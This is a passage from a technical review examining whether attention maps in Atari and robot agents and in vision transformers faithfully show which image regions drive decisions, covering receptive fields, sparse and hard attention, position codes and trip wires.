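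The remaining score in Beamrider also does not show that the dark regions were useful. A cell with a weight of 0.9 still has a weight of 0.1 under the inverted mask, so the agent has not lost the attended regions completely. The agent also has a recurrent memory before the mask. And a broken policy that happens to fire constantly may beat random play in a shooting game without using the screen. Setting only the low mask values to zero and leaving the high ones unchanged, as in the S3TA test, would separate these explanations better.

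### Making the small weights exactly zero

The direct remedy is an attention step that gives most cells a weight of exactly zero. The simplest version keeps the $k$ largest softmax weights and discards the rest. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this semi-hard attention, because it makes a hard cut between the selected and discarded items but still assigns graded weights to the selected ones:

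$$w'_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in T} w_j} \;\text{ for } i \in T, \qquad w'_i = 0 \;\text{ for } i \notin T$$

Here $w_i$ is the softmax weight of item $i$, and $T$ is the set of the $k$ items with the largest weights. The rule is similar to the S3TA cutoff, but it keeps a fixed number of items instead of those above a fixed fraction of the peak weight, and the agent uses it during training. The guarantee therefore holds on every frame, even for a head that would otherwise spread its attention widely. But the designer must choose $k$ in advance, and the discarded cells receive no training signal through the attention step, so a useful cell that never ranks among the top $k$ may stay undiscovered.

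Zhao used semi-hard attention in an agent that plans its way across small grid worlds full of lava. The agent's world model predicts the effect of an action using only a selected set of squares, for example 8 of the 64. In layouts unlike those in training, agents with semi-hard attention succeeded more often than agents with soft attention, over 20 training runs each. Selecting 4 or 8 squares worked better than selecting 2 or 16. Zhao suggests that soft attention makes it harder to learn to separate the relevant squares, because the weights of the irrelevant ones never reach zero.

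Zhao first tried a fully hard selection, in which each square was either in or out. It failed because the model had to learn how the world works before it could learn which squares to select, but learning how the world works required selecting the right squares. Semi-hard attention avoids this by training the selection and the prediction together. The selected squares show what the model used to predict the effect of an action, but they account for only part of the agent's decision, because the value estimator, which rates the predicted result, still takes every square as input.

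Training without gradients also avoids the training problem. AttentionAgent learns by evolution, which tries variations of the network's parameters and favours those that score well, so abrupt changes in a top-ten ranking do not prevent it from learning. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) builds on it with an agent that ranks rough object-like regions instead of square patches, which leaves fewer and smaller items to compare. The sparse masked attention policies of Horsch and colleagues (2026) also switch off individual weights.

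Sparse attention replaces softmax itself with a function that can output zeros. The most common family is called α-entmax:

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the match score, and the brackets turn negative numbers into zero. The threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights add up to one, and every cell that scores below a certain level gets a weight of exactly zero. The function becomes softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and is sparsemax at $\alpha = 2$.

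Vasylenko and colleagues show that, in the example with one best cell and 539 equal others, sparsemax gives the best cell all the weight once the gap reaches 1, however many other cells there are. For $\alpha = 1.5$, the gap has to reach 2. At a gap of 5, softmax leaves 78% of the weight on the dark cells, while both of these give them zero. Duarte and colleagues prove for the general case that removing the unattended cells from such an agent would not change its answers at all.

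Unlike top-k selection, entmax does not guarantee any zero weights. At a gap of 0.5, sparsemax gives each of the 539 cells a weight of about 0.0009, and these weights add up to about half the total. The number of zero weights also depends on the frame, so a designer cannot know beforehand how many cells will contribute.

Entmax is smooth enough for ordinary gradient training but takes more computation, because its threshold has no direct formula and the program has to search for it (*AdaSplash-2*, 2026). Entmax can also discard too much. Vasylenko and colleagues found that a fixed $\alpha$ and a fixed scale may not work well when many items are relevant, and they let each attention head learn to rescale its own scores. They tested this on language modelling and artificial memory tasks, and how well it works in game-playing agents is not yet known.

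Fully hard attention, which reads only the best match, gives the strongest guarantee but has been the most difficult to train. Sorokin and colleagues had trouble training their hard-attention Atari agent. Veličković and colleagues say that large transformers generally train poorly with hard attention, and they warn against switching to it after training with soft attention, because the highest score may belong to the wrong item.

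Mohsenvand's results are more encouraging. One network learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, using a soft count of each item's rivals. Its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096, but with a hard count and the same parameters it was at least 99.96% accurate at every size. A second network trained with hard decisions from the start, using straight-through gradients, which treat each abrupt decision as if it were smooth when adjusting the parameters. It was at least 99.95% accurate on sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten training runs. Both networks solved a clean sorting-like problem rather than a video game, but the results show that hard attention need not reduce accuracy.

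An attention weight of exactly zero removes only the cell's own value vector. The cell's score still helped determine which cells the agent selected, and the cell's content may already have spread to its neighbours. Zhao warns that if the agent first passes the cells through a layer in which they exchange information, each selected cell becomes a mixture of all of them, which defeats the purpose of selecting.

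## What one cell of the feature map contains

Each weight on an attention map applies to one cell of the feature map, but the viewer sees it displayed over a patch of the screen. This display is accurate only if the cell contains information from that patch alone, as the third of the five premises requires. That premise is false for S3TA and for most agents with a convolutional vision network. A cell with a high weight could therefore pass on information from well outside its patch, even if every other weight were exactly zero.

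### From 8 pixels to 36

The receptive field of a feature cell is the part of the input image that can affect it. Each convolutional layer widens this area. If a filter spans $k$ cells of the layer below, and those cells lie $j$ pixels apart on the screen, the width $r$ of the receptive field grows by $(k-1)j$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j$$

The filter sizes that Mott and colleagues list for S3TA give these widths, starting from a single pixel:

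| Stage | Filter | Spacing of the cells beneath it | Receptive field | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 × 8 | 1 pixel | 8 × 8 pixels | 0.2% |
| Second convolution | 4 × 4 | 4 pixels | 20 × 20 pixels | 1.2% |
| Convolutional LSTM, input filter | 3 × 3 | 8 pixels | 36 × 36 pixels | 3.9% |

On the displayed map, each cell covers a square of about 8 × 8 pixels, a twentieth of the area that can affect it. An enemy up to 14 pixels outside the bright square can therefore change the cell.

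Before training, pixels near the middle of the receptive field have the most influence on the cell, because more of the overlapping filters cover them. A pixel at the centre is connected to the cell by 16 routes through the layers, and a pixel in the corner by only one. Even so, 89% of routes start outside the 8 × 8 square, and training can strengthen any of them.

Because the receptive fields overlap, each pixel away from the screen's edge affects between 16 and 25 cells. An attention head can use any of these cells to locate a ghost, including one two rows away. If it uses that distant cell, the attention map is dark over the ghost.

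Pham and Cangelosi describe what looks like this effect in S3TA's maps. In Space Invaders, one head's bright spots lie above and to the left of the enemies, while another's lie below and to the left. In River Raid, one head lights up several places around a single fuel tank. An error in stretching the map over the screen would shift every head the same way at a given spot, so it cannot explain why the offsets differ between heads.

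### Spread through the convolutional LSTM

The 36 pixels apply only to the current frame. S3TA's convolutional LSTM updates each cell from two sources, the new features $F_t$ and its own previous output $H_{t-1}$. In the standard design, each gate has the form

$$g_t = \sigma\big(W_x * F_t + W_h * H_{t-1} + b\big)$$

where $*$ is a convolution, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are learned. Mott and colleagues give a single filter size of 3 × 3, which presumably applies to both convolutions. A cell can then take in content from its neighbours' previous outputs, which already contain content from their own neighbours. Information can move one cell further on every step, so the part of an earlier frame that can affect a cell grows by 16 pixels in width for each step back.

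| Steps back | Game frames back | Width of the area that can affect the cell | Share of the screen, for a cell near the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 pixels | 4% |
| 1 | 4 | 52 pixels | 8% |
| 3 | 12 | 84 pixels | 21% |
| 5 | 20 | 116 pixels | 40% |
| 8 | 32 | 164 pixels | 78% |
| 12 | 48 | 228 pixels | all |

Content from the bottom row takes the longest to reach a cell in the top row, 26 rows above. The input filter covers one of these rows, and content crosses the other 25 at one row per step. S3TA repeats each action for four frames, so the 25 steps last 100 game frames, or less than two seconds of play.

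This memory lies before the bottleneck. It processes the whole grid on every step, regardless of where the attention weights fall, so it can store a region that no head has ever attended to. Suppose an enemy appears in a corner and then leaves the screen. The convolutional LSTM could carry a trace of it across the grid to the cell under the player's ship, and a head that attends to the ship would pick up that trace as well. (The top LSTM, behind the bottleneck, can store only the image content that the heads have read.)

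### What can reach a cell and what training puts there

A receptive field sets an outer limit. Within it, a trained network may ignore most of what could arrive.

S3TA can carry a signal across the grid. A filter that copies each cell's left-hand neighbour moves a channel one cell to the right on each step. The gates would have to let the signal through every time, and each step squeezes it between −1 and 1 again, so fine detail would probably suffer more than a simple fact such as "enemy on the right". S3TA could learn such a filter, since Mott and colleagues trained it on stretches of 50 steps, twice as many as a signal needs to cross the grid vertically.

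S3TA gains little from learning this over long distances, though, because the attention step can read a distant cell directly. It gains much more over short distances, because the convolutional LSTM is the only part before the attention step that can compare frames to detect motion. A ball that moves more than 8 pixels between steps has usually entered another cell, so working out its direction requires content from a neighbouring cell. S3TA's cells therefore probably contain information about recent nearby events routinely, and summaries of the whole screen much more rarely.

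Mott and colleagues did not measure this. Their saliency test ran the agent for more than 200 ordinary frames, then blurred one spot at a time in the final frame only. This could detect influence from within the 36-pixel area, but it left intact whatever the memory had gathered from earlier frames. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to recover the position of a distant object from the contents of a single attended cell. Another would be to alter a distant region in the earlier frames only and record how much the attended cells change.

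### Drawing the map at the right size

The standard Atari network has the same receptive field of 36 pixels, but it first shrinks the frame to 84 × 84. One cell of its 7 × 7 grid can therefore draw on 18% of the frame. Stretching the grid over the frame turns each cell into a 12-pixel square, which is smaller than the region the cell draws on and often in the wrong place.

Pham and Cangelosi derive the error. For a pixel $l$ places into the receptive field of cell number $m$, the distance between its true position and its displayed position is, in rearranged form,

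$$D = (mS + l) - \frac{W}{W + S - L}\Big(mS + \frac{S}{L}\,l\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the width of the filter, $S$ is its step and $W$ is the width of the image. Treating the whole standard network as one filter with $L = 36$ and $S = 8$ gives no error at the centre of the middle cell, but the display puts the weights of the outermost cells 12 pixels too close to the edge, which is the full width of a square. The error is zero everywhere only when $S = L$, so that the filters do not overlap.

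Nikulin and colleagues visualize attention in their Free-Lunch Saliency agent by painting each cell's entire receptive field instead of stretching the attention map. The brightness of each field is proportional to the cell's weight, and overlapping fields are added together. Their network takes four stacked frames and has no memory, so the painted area includes every pixel that could have affected the attended cells. It does not show which of these pixels mattered, and the field of a single attended cell covers almost a fifth of the picture.

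Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, also reject stretching, which they call "highly inaccurate". Their agent adds a region-sensitive module to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The module produces two or more maps of 7 × 7 scores. For each map, Yang and colleagues take the highest score and compute how it would respond to a small change in each pixel:

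$$G^n = \frac{\partial \max_l A^n_l}{\partial S}$$

Here $A^n_l$ is the score of cell $l$ on map $n$, and $S$ stands for the input frames. The gradient is zero outside the receptive field of the top-scoring cell. Yang and colleagues usually display every pixel with a non-zero gradient at full strength, which nearly outlines that receptive field. They acknowledge that the marked areas are too large to single out individual objects.

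This makes some of Yang and colleagues' interpretations uncertain. In the racing game Enduro, one map highlights an area of mountains and sky shortly before a new race begins, and they suggest that the agent recognises dawn. That is plausible, but an area this large includes much else. The gradient also shows only why the cell scored highly, not which of its contents affected the action, and it leaves out the other 48 cells, whose weights are not zero.

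### The price of smaller receptive fields

A different vision network can make a cell's content more local, which a better display cannot do. Nikulin and colleagues built two versions of their agent, Sparse and Dense. The Sparse version keeps the standard network and produces coarse maps. The Dense version has smaller receptive fields and smaller steps between cells, which makes its maps crisp.

Five agents were trained for each version and game, and each agent was tested for 8,192 episodes. The Dense version fitted into graphics memory only with an extra step that sums the features over all cells. This step alone lowers scores, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns.

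| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Sparse, with summing | Dense, with summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Nikulin and colleagues conclude that the Dense version sacrifices score for crisp maps, but most of the apparent loss from small receptive fields seems to come from the summing step. Compared with the Sparse version that also uses summing, the Dense version scores higher in four games and clearly lower only in Beam Rider.

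Another of their experiments supports this. They moved the attention layer of the Sparse version to just after the first convolution, where each cell draws on only 8 × 8 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. The scores were close to or higher than the standard network's, but the maps looked less coherent. Evidently, a map can be harder for a person to interpret even when its weights correspond to the right pixels.

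Crisp maps also do not reliably resemble human attention. Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with recordings of where people look while playing. The Dense maps matched human gaze better than the Sparse ones in Breakout, but worse than chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. How closely a map matches human gaze does not, in any case, show what an agent uses.

Pham and Cangelosi designed an agent that keeps cells local and still scores well. It first applies filters that do not overlap, so each cell contains only the pixels of its own square. It then scales the cells by attention weights, and only afterwards applies ordinary overlapping filters. Over 57 games, this agent had a mean human-normalised score of 944% and a median of 157%, compared with 955% and 146% for a version with overlapping filters before the attention step. Without the later overlapping filters, the mean fell to 896%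 and the median to 134%. (Their table swaps the mean and median labels, probably by mistake, since a few very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median.)

This design restores the third premise with almost no loss in score, at least for agents of this kind. The small weights are still nonzero and the scaled cells stay in place, so later layers could amplify a cell with a small weight.

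Non-overlapping filters alone would not stop information from spreading across S3TA's feature map over time, because the convolutional LSTM would still mix neighbouring cells. Shrinking the LSTM's filters to 1 × 1 would confine each cell's memory to its own location, but the cells could then no longer track an object that moves from one to the next.

### Patch vectors in transformer encoders

Some recent robot agents place the attention step after a vision transformer. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. The policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on a real robot arm. A pretrained transformer, frozen during training, turns the camera image into patch vectors, and learned queries condense these into a short sequence for the policy. *Patch Policy* (2026) describes another robot controller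 that attends over pretrained patch vectors.

In a standard vision transformer, every patch vector takes in content from every other in the first layer, so each patch's receptive field is the whole image before the agent's own attention step begins. Overlaying that step's weights on the camera image would show which vectors the policy read, but each vector could contain information from anywhere in the image.

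Patch vectors keep local detail. Marangola and colleagues found that the transformer's summary vector, which describes the image as a whole, was not enough for precise manipulation. But Darcet and colleagues found that some background patches store information about the whole image instead. These patches have abnormally large vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, the large vectors appear around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training.

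Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the experiments on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They trained simple classifiers to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using a single vector from each photograph.

| Model | Ordinary patch | Patch with an abnormally large vector | Summary vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
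| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT III, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT v2, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

The effect also appears in OpenCLIP base and DeiT III medium, which are fairly small, so it is not limited to large models. Darcet and colleagues had already found abnormal vectors in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT III models, but in DINOv2 they found them only in the three largest sizes. The small DINOv2 model has no real outliers, and its 2% of patches with the largest vectors are barely better than the rest. The last two models process the image in stages of decreasing resolution, and the pattern is weak in one and reversed in the other.

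The column for ordinary patches may matter more for attention maps. In nearly every model, a randomly chosen patch vector identifies the photograph's content more than half the time, compared with once in a thousand for random guessing. Some of these patches lie on the object itself, so the figures overstate how much information comes from elsewhere in the photograph. They still suggest that the remaining patch vectors would contain some non-local information even if the abnormal ones were removed.

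Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the abnormally large vectors in one model to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. By editing the activity of such neurons, they could make the large vectors appear at any patch they chose, and the bright spots on the attention map moved with them. They could also move the vectors into an extra slot outside the image with no loss of accuracy. The position of such a bright spot therefore does not show where in the image the information came from.

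Adding registers, which are extra slots, makes the feature map cleaner but not complete. For some images, the largest model that Lappe and Giese tested relied on its registers and made almost no use of the patches.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* ranked image patches by how closely their vectors resembled the summary vector, then removed the corresponding pixels from the image and ran the model again. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-ranked, hardly affected accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked patches cut accuracy by up to 60%. The content of the vectors most like the summary evidently came from other parts of the image.

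Limiting how far patches can exchange information helps only partly. When each layer of a small transformer mixed patches only within small windows, the highest-ranked patch fell on the main object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. If the windows shift, information can still travel between them over several layers.

### Masking pixels before encoding

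The more thorough remedy is to remove unselected regions before the encoder can mix them with anything. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, call this early masking. In simplified notation, with an encoder $f$, a final classifier $g$, a soft mask $m$ and a mask $s$ of zeros and ones, the two arrangements are

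$$y_{\text{late}} = g\big(f(x) \odot m\big), \qquad y_{\text{early}} = g\big(f(x \odot s)\big)$$

A late mask applies after the encoder has already spread content across the image, whereas an early mask keeps the discarded pixels out of the encoder. Aniraj and colleagues implement early masking in a transformer by setting every match score to or from a discarded patch to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero in every layer.

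One experiment tested classifiers on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background matches the species 95% of the time during training. On the hardest group of test pictures, which pair a bird with the wrong background, early masking with a correct outline of the bird reached 97.2% accuracy and late masking reached 84.0%. Both methods used the same outline, so the gap shows how much background information can reach the answer through cells that lie on the bird.

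In the full system, a first network selects regions of the image and a second classifies the image from those regions alone. On a test that replaces each photograph's background with one from another category, the system's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for a standard classifier with an encoder of the same size.

The guarantee covers only the second network. The first still processes the whole image, so the shape and position of the area it selects can depend on the pixels it discards. A game-playing agent would also have to apply the mask before any visual memory. In S3TA, that memory is the convolutional LSTM, but the attention step selects cells using keys that the LSTM computes. S3TA would therefore need a separate network to scan the full screen and make the selection, and the part of the agent that picks actions would receive no information about an enemy that this network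 missed.

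## Position codes in keys and values

S3TA's weighted sum discards the layout of the screen, because adding the same products in a different order gives the same total. Mott and colleagues include the spatial basis, a set of 64 fixed channels, in every key and value to restore the position of whatever the agent attends to. The basis also describes the attention map's overall shape to the controller, the part of the agent that turns what was read into an action. That shape depends on the keys of all 540 cells, including the dark ones, so it breaks the fourth premise, that the choice of locations carries no information about the rest.

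Each spatial channel is a vertical wave multiplied by a horizontal wave. Each direction has eight waves, four cosines and four sines, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 products. For two cosines with frequencies $u$ and $v$, on a grid of $h$ rows and $w$ columns, the value in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$S_{i,j,(u,v)} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

A cosine of frequency 1 falls steadily from 1 at one edge of the screen to about −1 at the other, so its value gives a rough position. Higher-frequency waves refine it. If a head puts all its weight on one cell, the spatial channels of its answer are exactly that cell's 64 numbers, and later layers can compute the row and column from them.

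### How much agents need position

The Sparse agent of Nikulin and colleagues normally passes its 49 cells to the next layer separately, so a cell's place in the list reveals its location. Summing the cells first, with no spatial basis, lowered the agent's scores in all six games, for example from 6,634 to 3,356 in Beam Rider. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that the agent may have lost information about positions, such as where the ball and paddle are in Breakout.

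Breakout is an odd example, since it had the smallest drop, 17%. The agent still averaged 520 points, so it could probably locate the ball relative to the paddle. It may not need their absolute positions, because one cell's 36-pixel receptive field can contain both the paddle and a ball close to it. Summing also shrinks the network about sevenfold, from 1,836,710 parameters to 263,846, which alone could lower scores. Adding a spatial basis to the summed version would separate the two explanations, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try it.

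In later experiments, agents did well without an explicit position code. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged each channel over the whole grid, which differs from summing only by a constant factor. This raised the scores of enlarged Rainbow agents across 60 Atari games. They attribute the gain to easier training, because the layer after the vision network no longer has too many connections.

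In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Their largest averaging agent scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest standard agent, with 35% fewer parameters. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player. When they shifted the characters across the screen in one game, the averaging agent's action probabilities changed less than the standard agent's. Averaging therefore seems to remove some information about position, and losing it can help an agent generalise.

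The ablation by Nikulin and colleagues is thus only moderate evidence that agents need a position code. Both later studies mainly used a 15-layer vision network, which is much deeper than the one in the Sparse agent. A deep network can encode position in its features before the averaging step.

### Position from the edges of the image

A convolutional filter does the same computation everywhere, but its output can still reveal its position near the border of the image. Most networks surround each layer's input with extra cells (padding), usually zeros, so that the grid does not shrink. A filter that overlaps the padding can produce an output that it produces nowhere else, and later layers can pass this information about position inwards.

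In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two networks trained to classify photographs and trained one small layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' features. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true position.

| Input to the small layer | Photographs | Black images | White images |
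|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Features from VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Features from ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A blank image contains nothing that could indicate position, so the networks must have supplied that information. In VGG16, the correlation was only 0.10 using features from the first block of layers but 0.66 using those from the fifth, as expected if position information spreads inwards from the border. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38, but the network kept the weights it had learned with padding, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of padding. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

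Information about position can survive averaging over the whole grid. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a network saw a small picture in one of up to 49 squares on a black canvas and had to name the square after averaging each channel over space. It was right every time, and did equally well with two kinds of padding that don't use zeros. Randomly shuffling the averaged channels cut accuracy on the 49-square canvas to 21.4%, so the network had evidently stored position in *which* channels were active. But it was trained specifically to report position, so the experiment doesn't show that a game-playing agent would learn to do this.

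S3TA evidently uses padding, since without it the two convolutional layers would produce a grid of 24 × 18 cells instead of 27 × 20. Within a single frame, the padding can affect only the outer two rings of cells. The convolutional LSTM could then spread this effect to the middle of the screen in about 12 steps, or less than a second of play. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their vision network may produce some information about absolute position, though they expect it to be limited. Removing the spatial basis from the values would therefore not guarantee that the answers contain no information about position.

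### The position channels describe the whole map

The attention step treats the spatial channels like any others and sums them under the attention weights. For the cosine channels, a head's answer contains

$$p_{(u,v)} = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

These sums are Fourier coefficients of the attention map, and each measures how closely the map matches a particular wave. S3TA uses only low frequencies, so the 64 coefficients amount to a blurred copy of the map that loses most detail finer than about 5 columns or 7 rows. The controller would receive this copy even if all 120 content channels were blank.

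A single row of 20 columns is enough to show what the copy reveals. Suppose a head searches for enemies and divides its weight equally among those it finds. The vertical wave is constant along the row, so only the horizontal cosines matter. With enemies in columns 4 and 16, the first coefficient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\tfrac{4\pi}{20}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\tfrac{16\pi}{20}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 - 0.81) = 0$$

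| Attention in the row | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One enemy, column 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Two enemies, columns 4 and 16 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Equal weight on all 20 columns | about 0 | 0 |

The first coefficient gives a kind of average position, which is the middle of the row in all three cases. The second coefficient differs between the cases. Since $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$, a single spot with first coefficient $c_1$ always has a second coefficient of $2c_1^2 - 1$, and spreading the weight over several columns raises the second coefficient above this value. The controller can therefore distinguish one enemy from two without receiving any description of an enemy.

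Content channels alone are poor at counting objects. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) compares a picture of one cat with a picture of two identical cats. Soft attention gives the single cat a weight of 1 and each of the two cats a weight of 0.5, so the weighted sum is the same. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by feeding the attention weights into a counting module. S3TA's spatial basis supplies a coarse version of the same information.

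Positions without content can be enough to control a robot. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a softmax over space to each of 32 feature channels and passed on only the average coordinates, a total of 64 numbers. Policies using these coordinates succeeded 90.0% of the time on three short manipulation tasks, compared with 81.1% for policies using the average strength of each of 512 channels. The coordinates did worse on a task that required hanging up a tool precisely using low-resolution images, with a success rate of 4.7% compared with 7.3%.

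An average coordinate reveals less about a map's shape than Fourier coefficients do, because enemies in columns 4 and 16 have the same average as one in column 10. The controller also needs information about what each coordinate refers to. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the coordinate pairs among the channels, success on the three tasks fell to 33.0%. In S3TA, the top LSTM receives the queries along with the answers, so it has a record of what each head searched for.

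How far can one dark cell shift the position code? Suppose its content changes and its weight rises from $A_k$ to $A'_k$, while the other match scores stay the same. If $S_k$ is the cell's code and $r$ is the weighted average code of the other cells, the shift is

$$p' - p = (A'_k - A_k)(S_k - r)$$

The code shifts only if the cell's weight changes, which also changes the displayed map. Anyone with the complete map could calculate every position channel. However, dark regions in a single map can still be relevant. If a head has found one ghost, adding a second in a dark corner would draw away about half the weight and could change the action.

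A coarser position code would reduce this leak. But an agent that can find a ball by searching the screen must depend on the whole screen to some degree, because the search result has to change if the ball is somewhere else.

### "What" and "where" queries

S3TA can also read a location without searching. Of the 72 numbers in a query, 8 multiply the content channels of each key and 64 multiply its spatial channels. The match score is the sum of the two parts:

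$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \text{what}_{i,j} + \text{where}_{i,j}$$

A pure "what" query has zeros in its spatial part, so it matches cells by their content, and the spatial channels of the answer give their location. A pure "where" query has zeros in its content part and reads whatever is at a given place. Mixed queries can select, for example, enemies in the top left corner.

With a pure "where" query, the current frame cannot affect the attention weights. Changing a dark region leaves the map and the position channels unchanged, so this leak is closed for the current frame. The query still depends on earlier frames through the agent's memory.

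The two parts can be separated because S3TA keeps content and position in different channels. Other position codes mix them. According to Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, RoPE, a popular position code for language models, entangles the two, which can hurt performance when a task requires matching on each independently.

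Mott and colleagues show which part of a query dominates by subtracting "where" from "what" in each cell, capping the difference at $\pm\log 10$ (a tenfold ratio) and multiplying it by the attention weight. They colour the result red for content and blue for position. In the racing game Enduro, one head scans the horizon with a mixed query and turns red once it starts tracking a car. A second head is mostly blue and attends to the road just ahead of the player. A third is mostly red and follows the player's car and the score.

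These colours can mislead, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores. Suppose the content part adds 10 in every cell, while the position part adds 6 in one cell and 0 elsewhere. Position alone decides where the attention goes, yet the bright cell appears fully red because the content part is still larger there by 4. Subtracting each part's average over the screen before comparing them would avoid this.

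Content elsewhere can also affect the attention on a blue spot. If position gives a spot a lead of 4 and no other cell has relevant content, the spot is fully blue. But if an enemy then adds 6 to the score of a distant cell, that cell leads by 2 and receives about 88% of the weight the two cells share. Only a query whose content part is the same everywhere, whatever is on the screen, prevents this leak completely.

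### Trip wires

In several games, S3TA attends to an empty place and acts when something enters it. Mott and colleagues call such places trip wires. For most of the game, the useful information from a trip wire is that nothing is there. The two bright spots beside the ship in Space Invaders are an example. In Breakout, attention first spreads around the ball, then narrows to a short line on its path. When the ball crosses that line, the paddle moves towards it.

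Acting on an absence is not in itself leakage. If a bullet painted on the trip wire makes the ship dodge, the action depends on a region that the map shows as bright, so the map is correct. But a viewer who expects attention to mark objects may dismiss a bright patch of empty space as noise. Saliency methods that blur the image miss such a patch, because blurring an empty black area changes nothing. Mott and colleagues consider it an advantage of their approach that it can reveal decisions based on absent objects.

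Whether the map is also complete depends on the query behind the trip wire. With a "where" query, the head attends to a fixed spot, and a bullet elsewhere on the screen has no effect on its weights. But a head whose query matches bullets might settle on the same spot only because there are none on the screen. Its resting position would then depend on the whole screen being clear, and the controller could use that information. A bullet painted into a dark region of the map would pull the attention away and might change the action. This head leaks information from the dark region, even though both heads can produce the same map on the same frame.

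The mostly blue head in Enduro is probably of the "where" type, unless a constant offset has distorted its colour. In Breakout, the attention map narrows when the ball passes a certain point, before it reaches the line. The ball's position must therefore already affect the weights, either through the keys or through queries based on earlier frames.

Editing a dark region and checking whether the map moves would distinguish the two types. Mott and colleagues made a similar edit in Seaquest by drawing a fish into the image from the left at a time when none ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only in the image, so it survived, and the submarine turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues present this as evidence that attended objects influence the agent's actions. The result also means that, before the edit, the agent's behavior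 depended on there being no fish on the left. The equivalent test for Space Invaders would be to draw a bullet well away from both trip wires and check whether either spot moves.

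## The choice of patches as a message

AttentionAgent's controller receives the coordinates of ten patches but none of their content, so any information it gets about the current frame must come from which patches the agent selected.

### From 529 patches to twenty numbers

Tang and colleagues trained AttentionAgent on two games. In CarRacing, it steers a car around a randomly generated track. In DoomTakeCover, it moves left, moves right or stands still to dodge the fireballs that monsters launch at it.

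To get its 529 patches, the agent slides a 7 × 7 window over the shrunken 96 × 96 frame in steps of four pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap by three. Each patch has 147 colour values, and two small learned layers turn these into a key and a query of only four numbers each. The agent then compares every patch with every other. Leaving out constant terms,

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{147}}\right), \qquad I_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}$$

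Here $X$ is the table of patches, $W_k$ and $W_q$ are the learned weights, and the softmax makes each row of $A$ add up to one. Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote. Each patch divides one vote among all the patches, including itself, and $I_j$ is the total that patch $j$ receives. The agent sorts the patches by their totals and keeps the top ten. It passes the row and column of each patch's centre to an LSTM with 16 units, which picks the action.

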